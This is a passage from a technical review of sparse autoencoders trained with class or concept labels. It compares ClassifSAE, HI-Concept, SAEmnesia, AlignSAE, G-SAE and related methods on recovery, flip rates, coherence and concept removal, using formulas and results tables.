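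However, the conditional rate favours codes with few active latents. In the news experiments, about two or fewer of the 20 class latents are active on an average text. If only one is active, removing it leaves only the decoder's constant term, and the language model's answer no longer depends on the text. A high conditional flip rate may therefore partly reflect how little of the code remains after the removal.

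ConceptSim measures whether the texts that activate a latent resemble one another. Since a latent may take small positive values that are only noise, a Gaussian mixture model first separates the texts that really activate it from the rest. A separate network, Sentence-BERT, turns each activating text into a vector, and ConceptSim is the average cosine similarity over all pairs:

ConceptSim(j) = mean of cos(e(s), e(s′)) over pairs of texts s, s′ that activate j

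If three texts activate a latent and their pairs have similarities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, its score is 0.3. The overall score weights each latent by its number of pairs. A second latent with two texts and a similarity of 0.9 would bring the weighted average to 0.45, compared with 0.6 if both latents counted equally. The weighting keeps latents that fire on only a few near-identical texts from inflating the result.

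The case for using cosine similarity comes from *Evaluating Readability and Faithfulness of Concept-based Explanations* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2024). Three people rated how readable the concepts from a language model's neurons and SAE were, and Li and colleagues compared the ratings with several automatic measures. Embedding similarity had a Pearson correlation of 0.68 with the ratings of input patterns, about as high as a much more expensive GPT-4 score. But they compared words, mainly in the small model Pythia-70M, while ConceptSim compares whole texts. They also say more rigorous work still needs human evaluation.

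SentenceSim starts from the texts instead of the latents. It takes the five latents that each text activates most strongly and groups other texts by how many of those five they share. If latents track recognisable concepts, texts that share more of them should be more similar. On Pythia-410M, texts with the same top latents were more similar under ClassifSAE than under the methods Le Bail and colleagues compared it with.

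### The methods it competes with

The closest comparison is a post-hoc SAE of the kind described in the previous section. It is an ordinary TopK SAE with the same K and number of latents, trained without the head or the rate penalty, and a logistic probe selects 20 of its latents after training. Independent component analysis (ICA), an older statistical method, splits the activations into 20 components that are as independent as possible. These components are almost never exactly zero, so all 20 count as active on nearly every text.

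ConceptSHAP goes back to Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*. It learns a set of directions in activation space, multiplies each with the activation, and sets values below a threshold to zero. A two-layer network then maps these values back to an activation, which the classifier's remaining layers turn into a prediction. Training makes the correct class more probable, and a regulariser pulls each direction towards its nearest training examples and away from the other directions. Yeh and colleagues judge the whole set by its completeness:

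completeness = (accuracy from the concepts − chance) / (accuracy of the model − chance)

For a model with 95% accuracy on two balanced classes, concepts that allow 90% accuracy have a completeness of 40/45, or 0.89. Yeh and colleagues score the set as a whole because one missing concept can make the others useless. For example, if a model outputs yes exactly when an odd number of concepts are present, knowing all but one of them is no better than guessing. They divide the completeness among the concepts using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that gives ConceptSHAP its name.

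HI-Concept builds on ConceptSHAP. Zhao, Joty and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Language Models' Predictions with High-Impact Concepts*, found that ConceptSHAP's concepts could recover a language model's predictions, but that removing one of them often changed almost nothing. They added a reconstruction loss and a "causality loss", which falls as the removal of a concept changes the output more:

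L_cau = −Σ |output with the concept − output without it|

HI-Concept adds a loss that trains directly for the kind of change the flip rate measures. In Zhao and colleagues' ablation on BERT, removing a concept changed accuracy by an average of 10.54 percentage points with this loss, compared with 2.95 without it, while recovery accuracy stayed at 99.9%. Unlike ClassifSAE, HI-Concept also trains its reconstruction to reproduce the model's prediction.

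### Results on seven language models

Le Bail and colleagues tested all five methods on seven backbones and four datasets. They fine-tuned BERT, DeBERTa-v3, Pythia-410M, Pythia-1B and GPT-J on each task. For Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, they left the weights unchanged and learned a prompt embedding for each task. AG News contains short news stories in four classes, and IMDB contains long film reviews labelled positive or negative. The other two contain tweets, labelled by sentiment in one and by whether they are offensive in the other. Every method had to produce 20 concepts, and both SAEs used K = 10.

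The table below averages the results for each backbone over the four datasets.

| Backbone | Recovery, TopK SAE | Recovery, ClassifSAE | Recovery, HI-Concept | Conditional flips, TopK SAE | Conditional flips, ClassifSAE | Conditional flips, HI-Concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 97.4% | 97.5% | 99.3% | 2% | 10% | 30% |
| DeBERTa-v3 | 98.5% | 98.4% | 99.7% | 3% | 14% | 34% |
| Pythia-410M | 95.5% | 97.0% | 99.4% | 2% | 14% | 17% |
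| Pythia-1B | 98.1% | 95.9% | 99.5% | 4% | 15% | 17% |
| GPT-J | 94.5% | 97.1% | 99.4% | 9% | 12% | 26% |
| Mistral 7B | 91.3% | 95.9% | 99.0% | 12% | 11% | 16% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 88.9% | 96.4% | 98.3% | 16% | 18% | 7% |

ClassifSAE's latents are much more influential than the TopK SAE's on the first four backbones. On the two largest, the two methods cause nearly the same rate of flips, but ClassifSAE recovers far more of the model's decisions. On Llama, recovery rises from 88.90% to 96.35%, while conditional flips go from about 16% to 17.56%. Coherence also improves, with ConceptSim, on a standardised scale averaged over the datasets, increasing from 0.065 to 0.373.

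Much of Llama's gain in recovery comes from tweet sentiment, where the TopK SAE recovers only about 70% of the model's decisions and ClassifSAE recovers 93%. On the same task, removing a latent from the TopK SAE flips nearly 29% of labels, its highest rate anywhere. That figure means little, because a reconstruction that often changes the model's label may also switch labels easily when a latent is removed. Zhao and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they trained HI-Concept without its prediction loss. Removing a concept changed accuracy by 17 points, more than in the full method, but recovery dropped to 68%, and they concluded that the result could not be trusted.

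ClassifSAE usually does better than the plain SAE, but there are clear exceptions. On Pythia-1B, its average recovery is lower (95.94% against 98.08%), with the largest gap on film reviews (94.0% against 99.6%). This may be because training optimizes the block for the head but never optimizes the partial reconstruction. On Mistral, the plain SAE has a slightly higher flip rate (11.6% against 11.3%). Across the 28 combinations of backbone and dataset, ClassifSAE has the higher flip rate in 20 and the higher ConceptSim in 24.

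The detailed results come from a single random seed. An earlier version of the paper averaged over three seeds, but only for four Pythia models and two datasets. In that version, the flip rate for Pythia-1B on news stories was 0.87% with the plain SAE and 33.23% with ClassifSAE. In the later version, the rates were 2.87% and 22.10%. ClassifSAE has the higher rate in both versions, but the gap fell from about 32 to 19 percentage points, so small differences between individual results are weak evidence.

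ICA recovers more than 99% of decisions on five of the seven backbones. But removing one of its components flips under 4% of labels on average. Every component is also active on every text, so none can be used to identify a group of texts to interpret. ConceptSHAP's average flip rates are also below ClassifSAE's on every backbone, ranging from 0.5% on DeBERTa to 6.6% on BERT. ConceptSHAP is more competitive on ConceptSim, and on Llama it beats ClassifSAE on this metric for both tweet datasets.

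HI-Concept is the strongest competitor. It has the best recovery of the three methods in the table on every backbone, and it flips more labels than ClassifSAE on six of the seven. On BERT and DeBERTa, its flip rate is more than twice as high. This is partly expected, since HI-Concept trains for large output changes, but the changes are still real, and someone who wants a few directions with a strong effect on the output has good reason to choose it.

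But HI-Concept probably finds broader concepts than ClassifSAE. On news stories, an average HI-Concept direction is active on 26% to 64% of texts, depending on the backbone, compared with 8% to 10% for a ClassifSAE latent. With DeBERTa, removing a HI-Concept direction flips 81% of labels, and an average direction is active on 26% of texts, almost exactly the size of one class. This would fit each direction standing for a whole class. Zhao and colleagues themselves found that concepts from later layers mostly correspond to one class label. ClassifSAE's latents are more coherent by ConceptSim in 25 of the 28 combinations and more likely to distinguish topics within a class.

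Zhao and colleagues have some human evidence for HI-Concept. Four people read 100 news stories and marked up to three words they thought caused the model's prediction. HI-Concept gave these words an average impact score of 0.83, compared with 0.41 for ConceptSHAP. Le Bail and colleagues rely on automatic measures and example visualisations, so we don't know whether people would find ClassifSAE's latents more useful.

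ConceptSim is also uninformative on the film reviews, where all five methods score between 0.29 and 0.32 and the plain SAE beats ClassifSAE on three backbones. A general sentence encoder probably responds more to the subject the reviews share than to whether they are positive or negative. On news stories, where the classes are topics, the scores range from 0.06 to 0.16 and ClassifSAE comes first on every backbone.

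ClassifSAE trains much faster than HI-Concept, taking 14 minutes on Llama compared with 84. This is probably because HI-Concept's losses depend on the model's output, so every training step has to run the model's remaining layers, whereas ClassifSAE needs only the stored activations and labels.

### What the head and the penalty contribute

ClassifSAE adds a joint classifier head and a rate penalty to a TopK SAE. To isolate the effect of the class signal, Le Bail and colleagues trained versions with only the head, only the penalty, both, or neither, using Pythia-1B on news stories and several SAE sizes. For versions without the head, they used logistic regression to pick the 20 latents after training. They measured a latent's influence by how much removing it shifted the model's output probabilities, averaged over the texts where it was active.

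The head strongly increased this shift, and more so in larger SAEs. The penalty mainly increased ConceptSim, and the version with only the penalty had the highest ConceptSim of the four. Using both gave the best balance between recovery, influence and coherence. Neither addition was needed for high recovery.

The penalty uses no labels, so anyone training a post-hoc SAE could add it. On this backbone, that would bring most of the gain in coherence. The class signal mainly gives individual latents more influence on the prediction.

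Another experiment on Pythia-1B suggests why the plain SAE's latents have so little influence individually. Le Bail and colleagues assigned each latent to the class in which its mean activation was highest relative to its mean over all texts. They then removed a growing share of each class's latents, starting with the most active. With ClassifSAE, accuracy fell steadily as they removed more latents. With the plain SAE, accuracy fell much less at first, but the loss was about the same as with ClassifSAE once they had removed all of a class's latents.

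The plain SAE also found latents that matter to the class, but several were redundant, so removing one left the others to support the prediction. The joint head reduces this redundancy because it reads only 20 latents, and the loss therefore favors latents that add new information over those that repeat it. This is a considerable advantage for editing or explaining a prediction through a single latent, though the plain SAE may do nearly as well when a whole group of latents can be removed.

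On Pythia-1B, recovery declined steadily when Le Bail and colleagues moved the SAE to earlier layers. Activations there have not yet gathered information from the whole text, so a linear head has less class information to use. ConceptSim changed less regularly across layers but was generally higher in the later ones.

One misclassified news story shows how the class latents can help explain an error. Pythia-1B classified a story about Lithuania beating the United States at Olympic basketball as world news, but the dataset labels it as sports. Three class latents were active, two associated with sports and one with world news. Le Bail and colleagues used integrated gradients, an attribution method, to find the words that raised each latent's activation. The world-news latent responded strongly to "(AFP) AFP", the news agency's tag, which probably appears often in world news. HI-Concept's directions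 gave no comparable explanation for this story. The attributions are noisy, as Le Bail and colleagues acknowledge, but the explanation is easy to test by deleting the tag and rerunning the classifier.

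## Assigning one latent to each labelled concept

ClassifSAE reserves 20 latents for the joint head but does not specify what each one will represent, so someone has to interpret them after training. Alternatively, each concept can be assigned its own latent before training, with a loss that makes the latent fire on that concept. This requires a list of concepts and labels for the training activations, but nobody has to search for a concept's latent afterwards, and removing the concept means changing only that latent's activation.

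Most of the evidence for this approach comes from generative models, not classifiers. Of the six methods in this section, two edit the output of image generators, two work on language models, and one works on image encoders that feed a generative model. Only Concept-SAE includes experiments on image classifiers. All six could in principle use a classifier's activations, but removing bears from generated images doesn't show that a method can explain why a classifier recognises a bear.

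### Choosing a latent and strengthening it

SAEmnesia, which Cassano and colleagues presented at ICML in 2026, removes concepts from the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5. Its labels cover 20 objects, such as bears and flowers, and 50 artistic styles. The generator produces an image in 50 steps, and at each step the SAE's input is a grid of activation vectors, one per image patch. The labels come from the prompt, so if the prompt is for bears in a Cubist style, every patch gets both labels, even a patch that shows only background.

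Training begins without labels, with a TopK SAE that keeps 32 latents per patch. Cassano and colleagues then score every latent against every concept, using the normalised difference from SAeUron, and give each concept its highest-scoring latent. Only then do they fine-tune the SAE with labels:

loss = L_SAE + β(L_assign + η L_decor) + λ‖v‖₁

Here v is the code before TopK. For a patch with concept c, the assignment loss is

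L_assign = −log sigmoid(v_c), where sigmoid(v) = 1/(1 + e^(−v))

and v_c is the value of that concept's latent. A patch with several concepts gets the average of their losses. At v_c = 0 the loss is 0.69 and its slope is −0.5. At v_c = 3 the loss is 0.05 and the slope −0.05, so the push weakens as the latent becomes strongly active.

Because this loss uses the value before TopK, it can raise a latent that TopK would otherwise discard, which ClassifSAE's head can't do. In a version of SAEmnesia without the decorrelation term, moving the assignment loss from before TopK to after it reduced successful removals from 90.90% to 66.85%.

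The assignment loss rewards a latent for firing when its concept is present but has no term for inputs where the concept is absent. A latent that fired strongly on every input would satisfy it perfectly. Other parts of the training have to prevent this. The L1 penalty penalizes needless activation, TopK makes latents compete, and firing on the wrong patches usually worsens the reconstruction.

The decorrelation term also helps, but it only compares concepts from different groups, not one object with another. It averages the correlation between each object's latent and each style's latent over a batch, to discourage latents such as those for "bears" and "Cubism" from rising and falling together. Adding this term raised the main score for object removal from 89.82 to 91.51. Labelling the styles had a larger effect, raising the score from 85.59 to 89.82.

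For "Flowers", for example, fine-tuning raised the highest score of any latent from 0.0166 in SAeUron to 0.0404 in SAEmnesia. With 32 active latents, an average one accounts for about 0.03 of all activation, so a difference of 0.04 between images with and without flowers is large. For most of the generation steps, a nearest-neighbour classifier that used only the top-scoring latent recognised the 20 objects almost as well as one that used the whole code. That comparison doesn't include the top latent of an SAE trained without labels, so it doesn't show how much of the concentration of object information in one latent is due to the labels.

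To remove an object, Cassano and colleagues multiply its latent by a negative number whenever the latent is more active than average. The main score averages three percentages: how often an image classifier no longer finds the removed object, how often it still recognises the other objects, and how often it still recognises the style. SAEmnesia, which binds each concept to a latent, reaches 91.51 on objects, compared with 82.29 for SAeUron, whose SAE is trained without labels. SalUn, which changes the generator's weights instead of using an SAE, scores higher, at 94.28, though SAEmnesia leads when the average includes style removal (94.85 against 92.43).

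The clearest practical gain is a shorter search for good settings. SAeUron requires a search over both the number of latents to edit and the strength of the edit. Testing 30 numbers of latents at 7 strengths each takes 210 evaluations per concept. SAEmnesia edits one latent, so only the 7 strengths need testing. Slower training offsets part of this saving, since each training step takes about 385 milliseconds instead of 71.

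Single-latent edits also combine better. After nine objects were removed in sequence, SAEmnesia suppressed them in 92.4% of cases and SAeUron in 64%. However, accuracy on the concepts meant to be kept was only 60.9% with SAEmnesia and 48.4% with SAeUron, so many accumulated edits cause considerable damage even when the latents are well separated.

### Penalising a latent that fires without its concept

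AlignSAE partly supplies the missing half of the loss. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on invented biographies of 1,000 people and asked it questions about six relations: birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and work city. The SAE encodes the activation at the last token of each question. It has six assigned latents, one per relation, and 10,000 free latents. If the question is about relation r, the binding loss is

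L_bind = −log [ e^(z_r) / Σ_s e^(z_s) ]

where s runs over all six relations. The loss falls when the correct latent rises or when any of the other five falls. But it depends only on the differences between the latents, so raising all six by the same amount leaves it unchanged. It also needs exactly one correct answer. That suits these questions but not a photograph that shows both a cat and a dog, or neither.

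G-SAE treats each concept as a separate yes-or-no question. Härle, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Guiding Monosemanticity*, train it mainly on the language model Llama 3 8B. A sigmoid keeps each latent between 0 and 1, and an assigned latent with value f and label y (1 if the concept is present, 0 if not) has the loss

L_bind = −y log f − (1 − y) log(1 − f)

averaged over the assigned latents. This binary cross-entropy rewards silence as directly as it rewards firing. Suppose two latents are assigned to "cat" and "dog". The table shows each loss for the same latent values, taken before G-SAE's sigmoid.

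| Method | Cat in photo; latents 2 and 0 | Cat in photo; latents 2 and 2 | Neither in photo; latents 2 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAEmnesia | 0.13 | 0.13 | no loss |
| AlignSAE | 0.13 | 0.69 | not defined |
| G-SAE | 0.41 | 1.13 | 2.13 |

SAEmnesia's assignment loss does not penalise the "dog" latent for activating on a photo without a dog. AlignSAE penalises this activation only in comparison with that of another concept's latent, such as "cat", while G-SAE penalises it regardless of what else is in the photo.

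To measure how well a single latent represents a concept, Härle and colleagues define a feature monosemanticity score. Let A be the accuracy of the best single latent at detecting the concept, A′ the accuracy of the next best once that one is gone, and G the average gain from letting a decision tree use more latents. The score for one concept is

FMS = A × [2(A − A′) + (1 − G)] / 2

A latent scores 1 if it classifies its concept perfectly (A = 1), the other latents classify that concept only at chance (A′ = 0.5), and adding them does not improve accuracy. Averaged over toxic language, Shakespearean style and 24 kinds of personal information, the score was 0.27 for a plain SAE and 0.52 for G-SAE. The plain SAE needed an average of 41 latents to match the accuracy of G-SAE's single best latent. For every concept, G-SAE's most informative latent was the one assigned to it.

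G-SAE's loss produces a good latent for a labelled concept, but other latents still carry information about that concept. The best latent has an average accuracy of 0.86, and the next best still reaches about 0.71, roughly the same as the best latent in the plain SAE (0.70). Härle and colleagues suggest a penalty on correlations between latents as future work.

### Readable latents that do not control the output

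AlignSAE already has such a penalty. It adds up the squared covariance between each assigned latent r and each free latent j:

L_decor = Σ_r Σ_j Cov(z_r, z_j)²

If an assigned latent is 1 on half of the questions and 0 on the rest, a free latent that copies it has a covariance of 0.25 with it and adds 0.0625 to the loss. An unrelated free latent adds nothing.

A third loss, the value loss, trains a small network for each relation to predict the answer's first token from the assigned latent's activation alone. This should make the latent carry some information about the answer as well as the type of question. But a single number can't encode much about the answer when there are 341 possible universities, and the value loss remained high at about 3.4.

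Yang and colleagues test binding and control separately. Binding accuracy is the share of questions for which the correct latent is the most active of the six, so chance is about 0.167. They test control with a swap, in which they take a question about one relation and add α times the dictionary direction of another relation's latent to GPT-2's activation. The swap succeeds if GPT-2 then gives the correct answer for the second relation and the same person. In one example, the question was where someone went to college, and adding the direction for "major" made GPT-2 answer "Dance", which was that person's major.

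Both results depend strongly on the layer.

| Measure | Layer 0 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Binding accuracy, test questions | 0.238 | 1.000 |
| Binding accuracy, unseen question templates | 0.165 | 0.912 |
| Successful swaps | 0.040 | 0.847 |
| Squared reconstruction error | 0.000065 | 0.074 |

At layer 0, the activation at the last token has probably gathered little information from the rest of the question, which would leave a binding loss little to extract. By layer 6, the relation is available even when the question uses a new template, such as "What is X's alma mater?" instead of "Where did X go to college?". The reconstruction error is over a thousand times larger at layer 6, but it is not normalised, so part of the gap may reflect larger activations.

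Yang and colleagues then removed one loss at a time at layer 6 and chose the best edit strength for each version.

| Loss removed | Binding accuracy, unseen templates | Successful swaps | Edit strength α |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.912 | 0.847 | 2 |
| Binding | 0.167 | 0.053 | 0.1 |
| Decorrelation | 0.689 | 0.046 | 10 |
| Value | 0.172 | 0.720 | 100 |

Without decorrelation, the assigned latents still identify the relation in over two thirds of the questions with unseen templates, but swaps almost never work. Yang and colleagues attribute this to relation information leaking into the free latents.

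Leakage could have this effect because a free latent can reconstruct the concept in place of the assigned one. Suppose every question about a birth city adds the direction u to the activation. If a free latent fires on these questions and has u as its dictionary direction, the reconstruction is already correct. The assigned latent can satisfy the binding loss by firing on the same questions, but its dictionary direction has nothing left to reconstruct and need not point along u. If it doesn't, adding it to the activation has little effect on GPT-2. With the decorrelation penalty, the free latent is penalized for copying the assigned one, so the assigned latent has to supply u.

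Removing the value loss gives the opposite pattern: binding is at chance, but 72% of swaps succeed. The binding result is odd because the binding loss was still in place, and Yang and colleagues don't explain it. The swaps also needed an edit 50 times as strong as in the full method, which may take the activation far outside its normal range.

Even with all the losses in place, perfect binding doesn't guarantee control. A harder task used 20 relations. GPT-2 had to combine two of them, as in finding the friend of someone's mentor, and name both people in order. The correct latent was the most active at both steps in every case, yet at best 7.86% of swaps succeeded, compared with at most 2.7% for an SAE trained without labels. Yang and colleagues point out that the edit changes one position in one layer, while the second answer depends on information that GPT-2 gathers from all the earlier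 words.

Latents trained without labels show a similar gap between the concept they match and their effect on the output. In *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues trained a plain SAE with 65,536 latents on the image encoder CLIP. They measured how well each latent's activations matched a named concept, then fixed the latent at a high value while LLaVA, a language model that receives CLIP's output, described a blank white image in one word. Fixing a latent that matched "dishwasher" made LLaVA answer "dishwasher", but fixing one that matched "rubble" made it answer "shadow".

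About 39% of the latents were more readable than average, and 44% steered LLaVA better than average. If the two properties were unrelated, about 17% of latents would have both, and 18.84% did. Another 19.87% were readable but steered poorly. A latent's readability in this SAE is therefore a poor predictor of whether it can control the output.

### Training in two stages

SAEmnesia needs an initial stage without labels because it has to score the latents before assigning them. AlignSAE does not need this stage, since its assigned latents are interchangeable at the start. Yang and colleagues still train it for 100 epochs on reconstruction alone, then 500 with all the losses, because they expected the binding of concepts to latents to be unstable otherwise.

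Their own test, however, suggests that the first stage is mainly useful for building a good sparse dictionary, and that the labels can bind the assigned latents without it. Without the first stage, binding accuracy on held-out questions was 0.970, slightly higher than the 0.954 with it. But the reconstruction loss rose from 0.026 to 0.041, the sparsity loss rose from 0.021 to 0.268, and the free latents became far more correlated with one another.

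When the labels cover both objects and styles, SAEmnesia gets similar results whether it trains with labels from the start or in two stages, with average scores of 90.85 and 91.51 respectively. With object labels only, the gap was much larger, at 66.82 for training with labels from the start and 85.59 for the two-stage version. The initial stage may matter more when the labels describe less of what the activations contain.

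Someone with a good published SAE can also use labels to add assigned latents to it later. Härle and colleagues tried this with G-SAE and got higher monosemanticity scores than when they used labels from the start, with 0.49 compared with 0.42 for toxicity. Reconstruction was worse on all three datasets, most clearly for personal information, where the error was 0.008 instead of 0.002.

### Where the labels come from

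SAEmnesia gets its labels from prompts and AlignSAE gets them from the templates that generate its questions, so both need almost no extra labelling work. G-SAE relies on annotated datasets. It uses word-level labels where they exist, as with personal information, and otherwise gives every token the label of the whole text. Photographs and ordinary documents rarely have labels for every concept of interest, so other methods use another model to produce them.

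CB-SAE, from Kulkarni and colleagues, needs only a list of concept names. A smaller version of CLIP scores each image against every name, and these scores serve as labels. The method starts from the plain SAE with 65,536 latents, deletes those that are least readable and steer worst, and freezes the remaining 30,000 as free latents. It then adds an assigned latent for each listed concept that the free latents lack. The plain SAE, though trained on ImageNet, had missed 27% of a list of 4,729 ImageNet-related concepts.

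Another loss trains the new dictionary directions for steering. It passes the reconstruction through the concept encoder again and compares the output with the same labels, so changing a concept latent should change the reconstruction in a way the encoder can detect. This loss improved steering by 2.9%.

Across three generative models, CB-SAE improved readability by 32.1% and steering by 14.5% on average. Most of this gain seems to come from deleting weak latents rather than from the labels. With LLaVA, average readability was 0.154 in the original SAE, 0.238 among the latents that were kept, and 0.244 after adding the assigned ones. The assigned latents were more readable than the kept ones (0.323 against 0.238) but steered slightly worse (0.231 against 0.263). Some caution about the readability figure is also warranted because one CLIP model supplied the labels and another scored the result.

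*Concept-SAE* (Ding, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses more detailed labels and is the only method in this group with direct evidence from classifiers. A vision-language model marks each concept as present or absent, and a segmentation model outlines where it is, so each concept gets an existence score between 0 and 1 and a mask over the image. *Concept-SAE* first trains an encoder to predict the scores and masks from the backbone's activations, then a decoder to rebuild the activations from the scores and masks. Last, it trains 36 free latents to reconstruct whatever the concepts miss.

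One backbone is a ResNet-18 that predicts the gender label in CelebA, a dataset of celebrity portraits. All the concepts are facial, such as beards and eyes, so the concept part should reconstruct faces better than backgrounds. At layer 5, the error on the background was 1.472 times the error on the face. For a concept embedding model, an older method that learns only from presence labels, the ratio was 1.019. The masks seem to keep background information out of the concepts.

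Ding and colleagues also edited the existence scores on portraits that a classifier had misclassified. Raising "beard" and "Adam's apple" to 1 changed wrong predictions of "female" to "male", and setting them to 0 corrected the opposite error. The edits worked at both shallow and deep layers in the ResNet, and worked better at deeper layers in a vision transformer. But they used the correct answer to choose the direction of each edit, so the experiment shows that the classifier responds to these concepts but doesn't show that a weak "beard" score caused the original mistake.

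Labels from other models contain errors. Ding and colleagues warn that a wrong label may impose on the backbone a concept it doesn't use, and masks help little with concepts that have no clear location, such as a texture or a mood.

The supervised SAE of El Harzli, Wallner and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised sparse auto-encoders for interpretable and compositional representations*, puts the labels directly into the structure of the code. It reconstructs the prompt embeddings of Stable Diffusion 3.5, the vectors that tell the generator what to draw. Each concept, such as "blond hair" or "on horseback", has ten latents. They are zero in every prompt without the concept and take the same learned values in every prompt with it. The basic version needs no encoder, binding loss or L1 penalty, because the labels already determine which entries can be nonzero. If S is the set of concepts in a prompt,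 the reconstruction is

ĥ = Σ_k W_k ReLU(y_k), summed over the concepts k in S

where y_k holds the ten learned values and W_k the ten dictionary directions. Each term of the sum is the same vector in every prompt that contains the concept. One latent per concept would therefore fit the data equally well, and having ten doesn't test whether a concept needs several.

After training on about 1,500 prompts, El Harzli and colleagues replaced the latents for brown hair with those for blond hair in combinations that the training set lacked. The hair colour changed correctly in all of the more than 50 images they inspected, though they note this may be an easy case. The edits sometimes changed other parts of the image too, perhaps partly because this SAE has no free latents and so can't reproduce details of a prompt that aren't on the concept list. It also has no encoder, so it can't detect concepts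 in a new activation. Anyone studying a classifier would need the version with an encoder, which El Harzli and colleagues also describe.

### Where one latent per concept breaks down

All of these methods use a closed vocabulary, so an unlisted concept has no assigned latent. For such concepts, Cassano and colleagues suggest either training a new SAE or scoring the existing latents post hoc and using the best match. They tested the second option by training SAEmnesia on half of the styles and then removing the other half. Removal succeeded in 53.07% of cases, compared with 96.60% when SAEmnesia was trained on all the styles. SAeUron reached 50.69% in the same test. Training with labels for some concepts apparently does little to help remove others.

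Yang and colleagues also extended AlignSAE to a longer list of 91 relations from the knowledge base FB15K. The correct latent was the most active in 98.7% of training cases and 75.7% of cases with new templates or people, compared with about 1.1% by chance. Accuracy was noticeably lower for two relations that had only four and six example entities. Yang and colleagues reported no swap tests for this larger set, so it's unclear whether the latents would also control the answers.

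Similar concepts can still interfere after each has its own latent. In SAeUron, cats and dogs shared a latent that was the most active for both at 10 of the 50 generation steps. The main version of SAEmnesia also had this overlap at 10 steps. Its decorrelation term separates objects from styles but not cats from dogs, and its assignment loss doesn't penalise the cat latent for firing on a dog. A version trained with labels from the start reduced the overlap to 3 steps, perhaps because it didn't begin with the shared latent.

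Cassano and colleagues also tried replacing the assignment loss with a softmax over the whole code, which pushes down every latent except the correct one. This eliminated the overlap, but it lowered the average removal score from 85.59 to 79.9 in versions trained with object labels only, and accuracy on the styles fell from 75.09% to 57.71%. Forcing all the other latents down probably also suppresses those that encode the rest of the image. G-SAE, which penalises false activation only on its assigned latents, still shows slight activation on neighbouring concepts.

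Other concepts are too broad for a single latent. Cassano and colleagues used SAEmnesia to remove nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and counted detections of exposed body parts on a standard set of prompts. The count was 743 for the unedited generator, 18 for SAeUron, which needed 205 latents, and 47 for SAEmnesia with one latent edited. Editing two latents reduced it to 9. They chose two because the training data had separate prompts for naked men and naked women. The two-latent edit was also much stronger, with a multiplier of −600 instead of −49, so the extra latent may not account for the whole improvement.

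Toxicity is similar. Its monosemanticity score in G-SAE rose only from 0.26 to 0.37, while the average for personal information rose from 0.28 to 0.62. Härle and colleagues suggest dividing toxicity into narrower concepts such as hate speech and profanity, which would require new labels. None of the six methods determines how many latents a concept needs, so the researcher has to choose the number before training or, as with nudity, adjust it if one latent doesn't work.

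## Learning which latents belong to which classes

A latent for pointed ears would be useful for cats, foxes and some dogs, but these classes can't share it if each concept gets its own latent. ClasSAE (Stępień et al., 2026) learns a table of which latents serve which classes as it trains the SAE. Some latents end up serving one class and others many. To erase a class, one could then remove only the latents that serve no other class.

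### A table with a limited number of claims

The matrix M has a row for each latent and a column for each class. Each entry M_ic lies between 0 and 1, and a value near 1 indicates that latent i belongs to class c. M is computed from a second matrix of the same shape, Λ, whose entries are trainable and can take any real value.

If claims cost nothing, the best table would link every latent to every class and tell us nothing. ClasSAE therefore fixes the total number of claims:

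K = ρ · m

where m is the number of latents and ρ the average number of classes per latent. In the main experiments, the SAE has 16,384 latents, ImageNet has 1,000 classes, and ρ is 40. This gives 655,360 claims for 16.4 million latent-class pairs, so about 4% of pairs can have one, and an average class has about 655 latents.

The claims need not be spread evenly. A trainable vector κ, with one number per latent, splits them up:

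k_i = K · softmax(κ)_i

The budgets k_i add up to K, so a larger budget for one latent leaves less for the others. Row i of M gives weights near 1 to roughly the k_i classes with the highest values in row i of Λ. With three latents and four classes, a softmax output of (0.25, 0.5, 0.25) would assign two classes to the second latent and one to each of the others.

### A top-k that gradients can pass through

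Choosing the k_i highest values is a top-k operation, which is hard to train. *Differentiable Top-k Operator with Optimal Transport* (Xie, Dai and colleagues, 2020) explains that the step from scores to selected entries is discontinuous. A small change in a score usually changes nothing, but at the boundary it switches an entry from 0 to 1. Gradient descent therefore gets no useful signal about what to select. The paper replaces the operation with a smooth approximation based on optimal transport, a method for moving mass between distributions as efficiently as possible.

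ClasSAE uses a faster approximation from Struski, Bednarczyk and colleagues (2025), in *LapSum*. It turns each score v_j into a weight

p_j = ψ((v_j − t)/α)

where ψ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1, the cumulative distribution function of the Laplace distribution:

ψ(u) = ½e^u if u ≤ 0, and 1 − ½e^(−u) if u > 0

LapSum sets the threshold t so that the weights add up exactly to the budget. The budget need not be a whole number. This threshold always exists and is unique, and a formula gives it directly once the scores are sorted. The temperature α controls how sharp the selection is. For the scores 3, 2, 1 and 0 and a budget of 2, the threshold is 1.5 by symmetry, and the weights are as follows.

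| Score | Weight at α = 1 | Weight at α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.888 | 1.000 |
| 2 | 0.697 | 0.997 |
| 1 | 0.303 | 0.003 |
| 0 | 0.112 | 0.000 |

At α = 0.1, the result is almost a hard top-2. At α = 1, raising the third score by 0.1 increases its weight by about 0.019. Because the weights have a fixed total, the threshold moves up, lowering the second weight by 0.011 and the other two by 0.004 each. Every score gets a gradient.

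The exact total matters for ClasSAE because only the limit on claims gives the table meaning. *Differentiable Fast Top-K Selection for Large-Scale Recommendation* (2025) describes an operator that takes less compute, but *Fast LapSum* (Antczak, Książek and colleagues, 2026) reports that its weights only approximately add up to the budget. The operator always places the threshold halfway between the last selected score and the first rejected one, so the other scores don't affect the threshold.

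### Scoring an input against a class

ClasSAE applies the soft top-k a second time, to the latents of each input x. The budget here is L0(x), the number of latents active on x, and the weight p_i(x) indicates whether latent i belongs to the selection. The score for class c is the share of the selected latents that have a claim on c:

s_c(x) = (1/L0(x)) Σ_i p_i(x) M_ic

Suppose an input selects four latents and three of them belong to class A. Then s_A = 0.75. If two of the four also belong to class B, then s_B = 0.5. The scores can add up to more than 1 because a latent can belong to several classes. The class with the highest score can also be used as the prediction.

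The score depends on which latents are selected for an input, not on how strongly they fire. Stępień and colleagues designed it this way because the size of an activation depends on what reconstruction requires. If the score used activation sizes, one very active latent could outweigh the other 40 on the same input.

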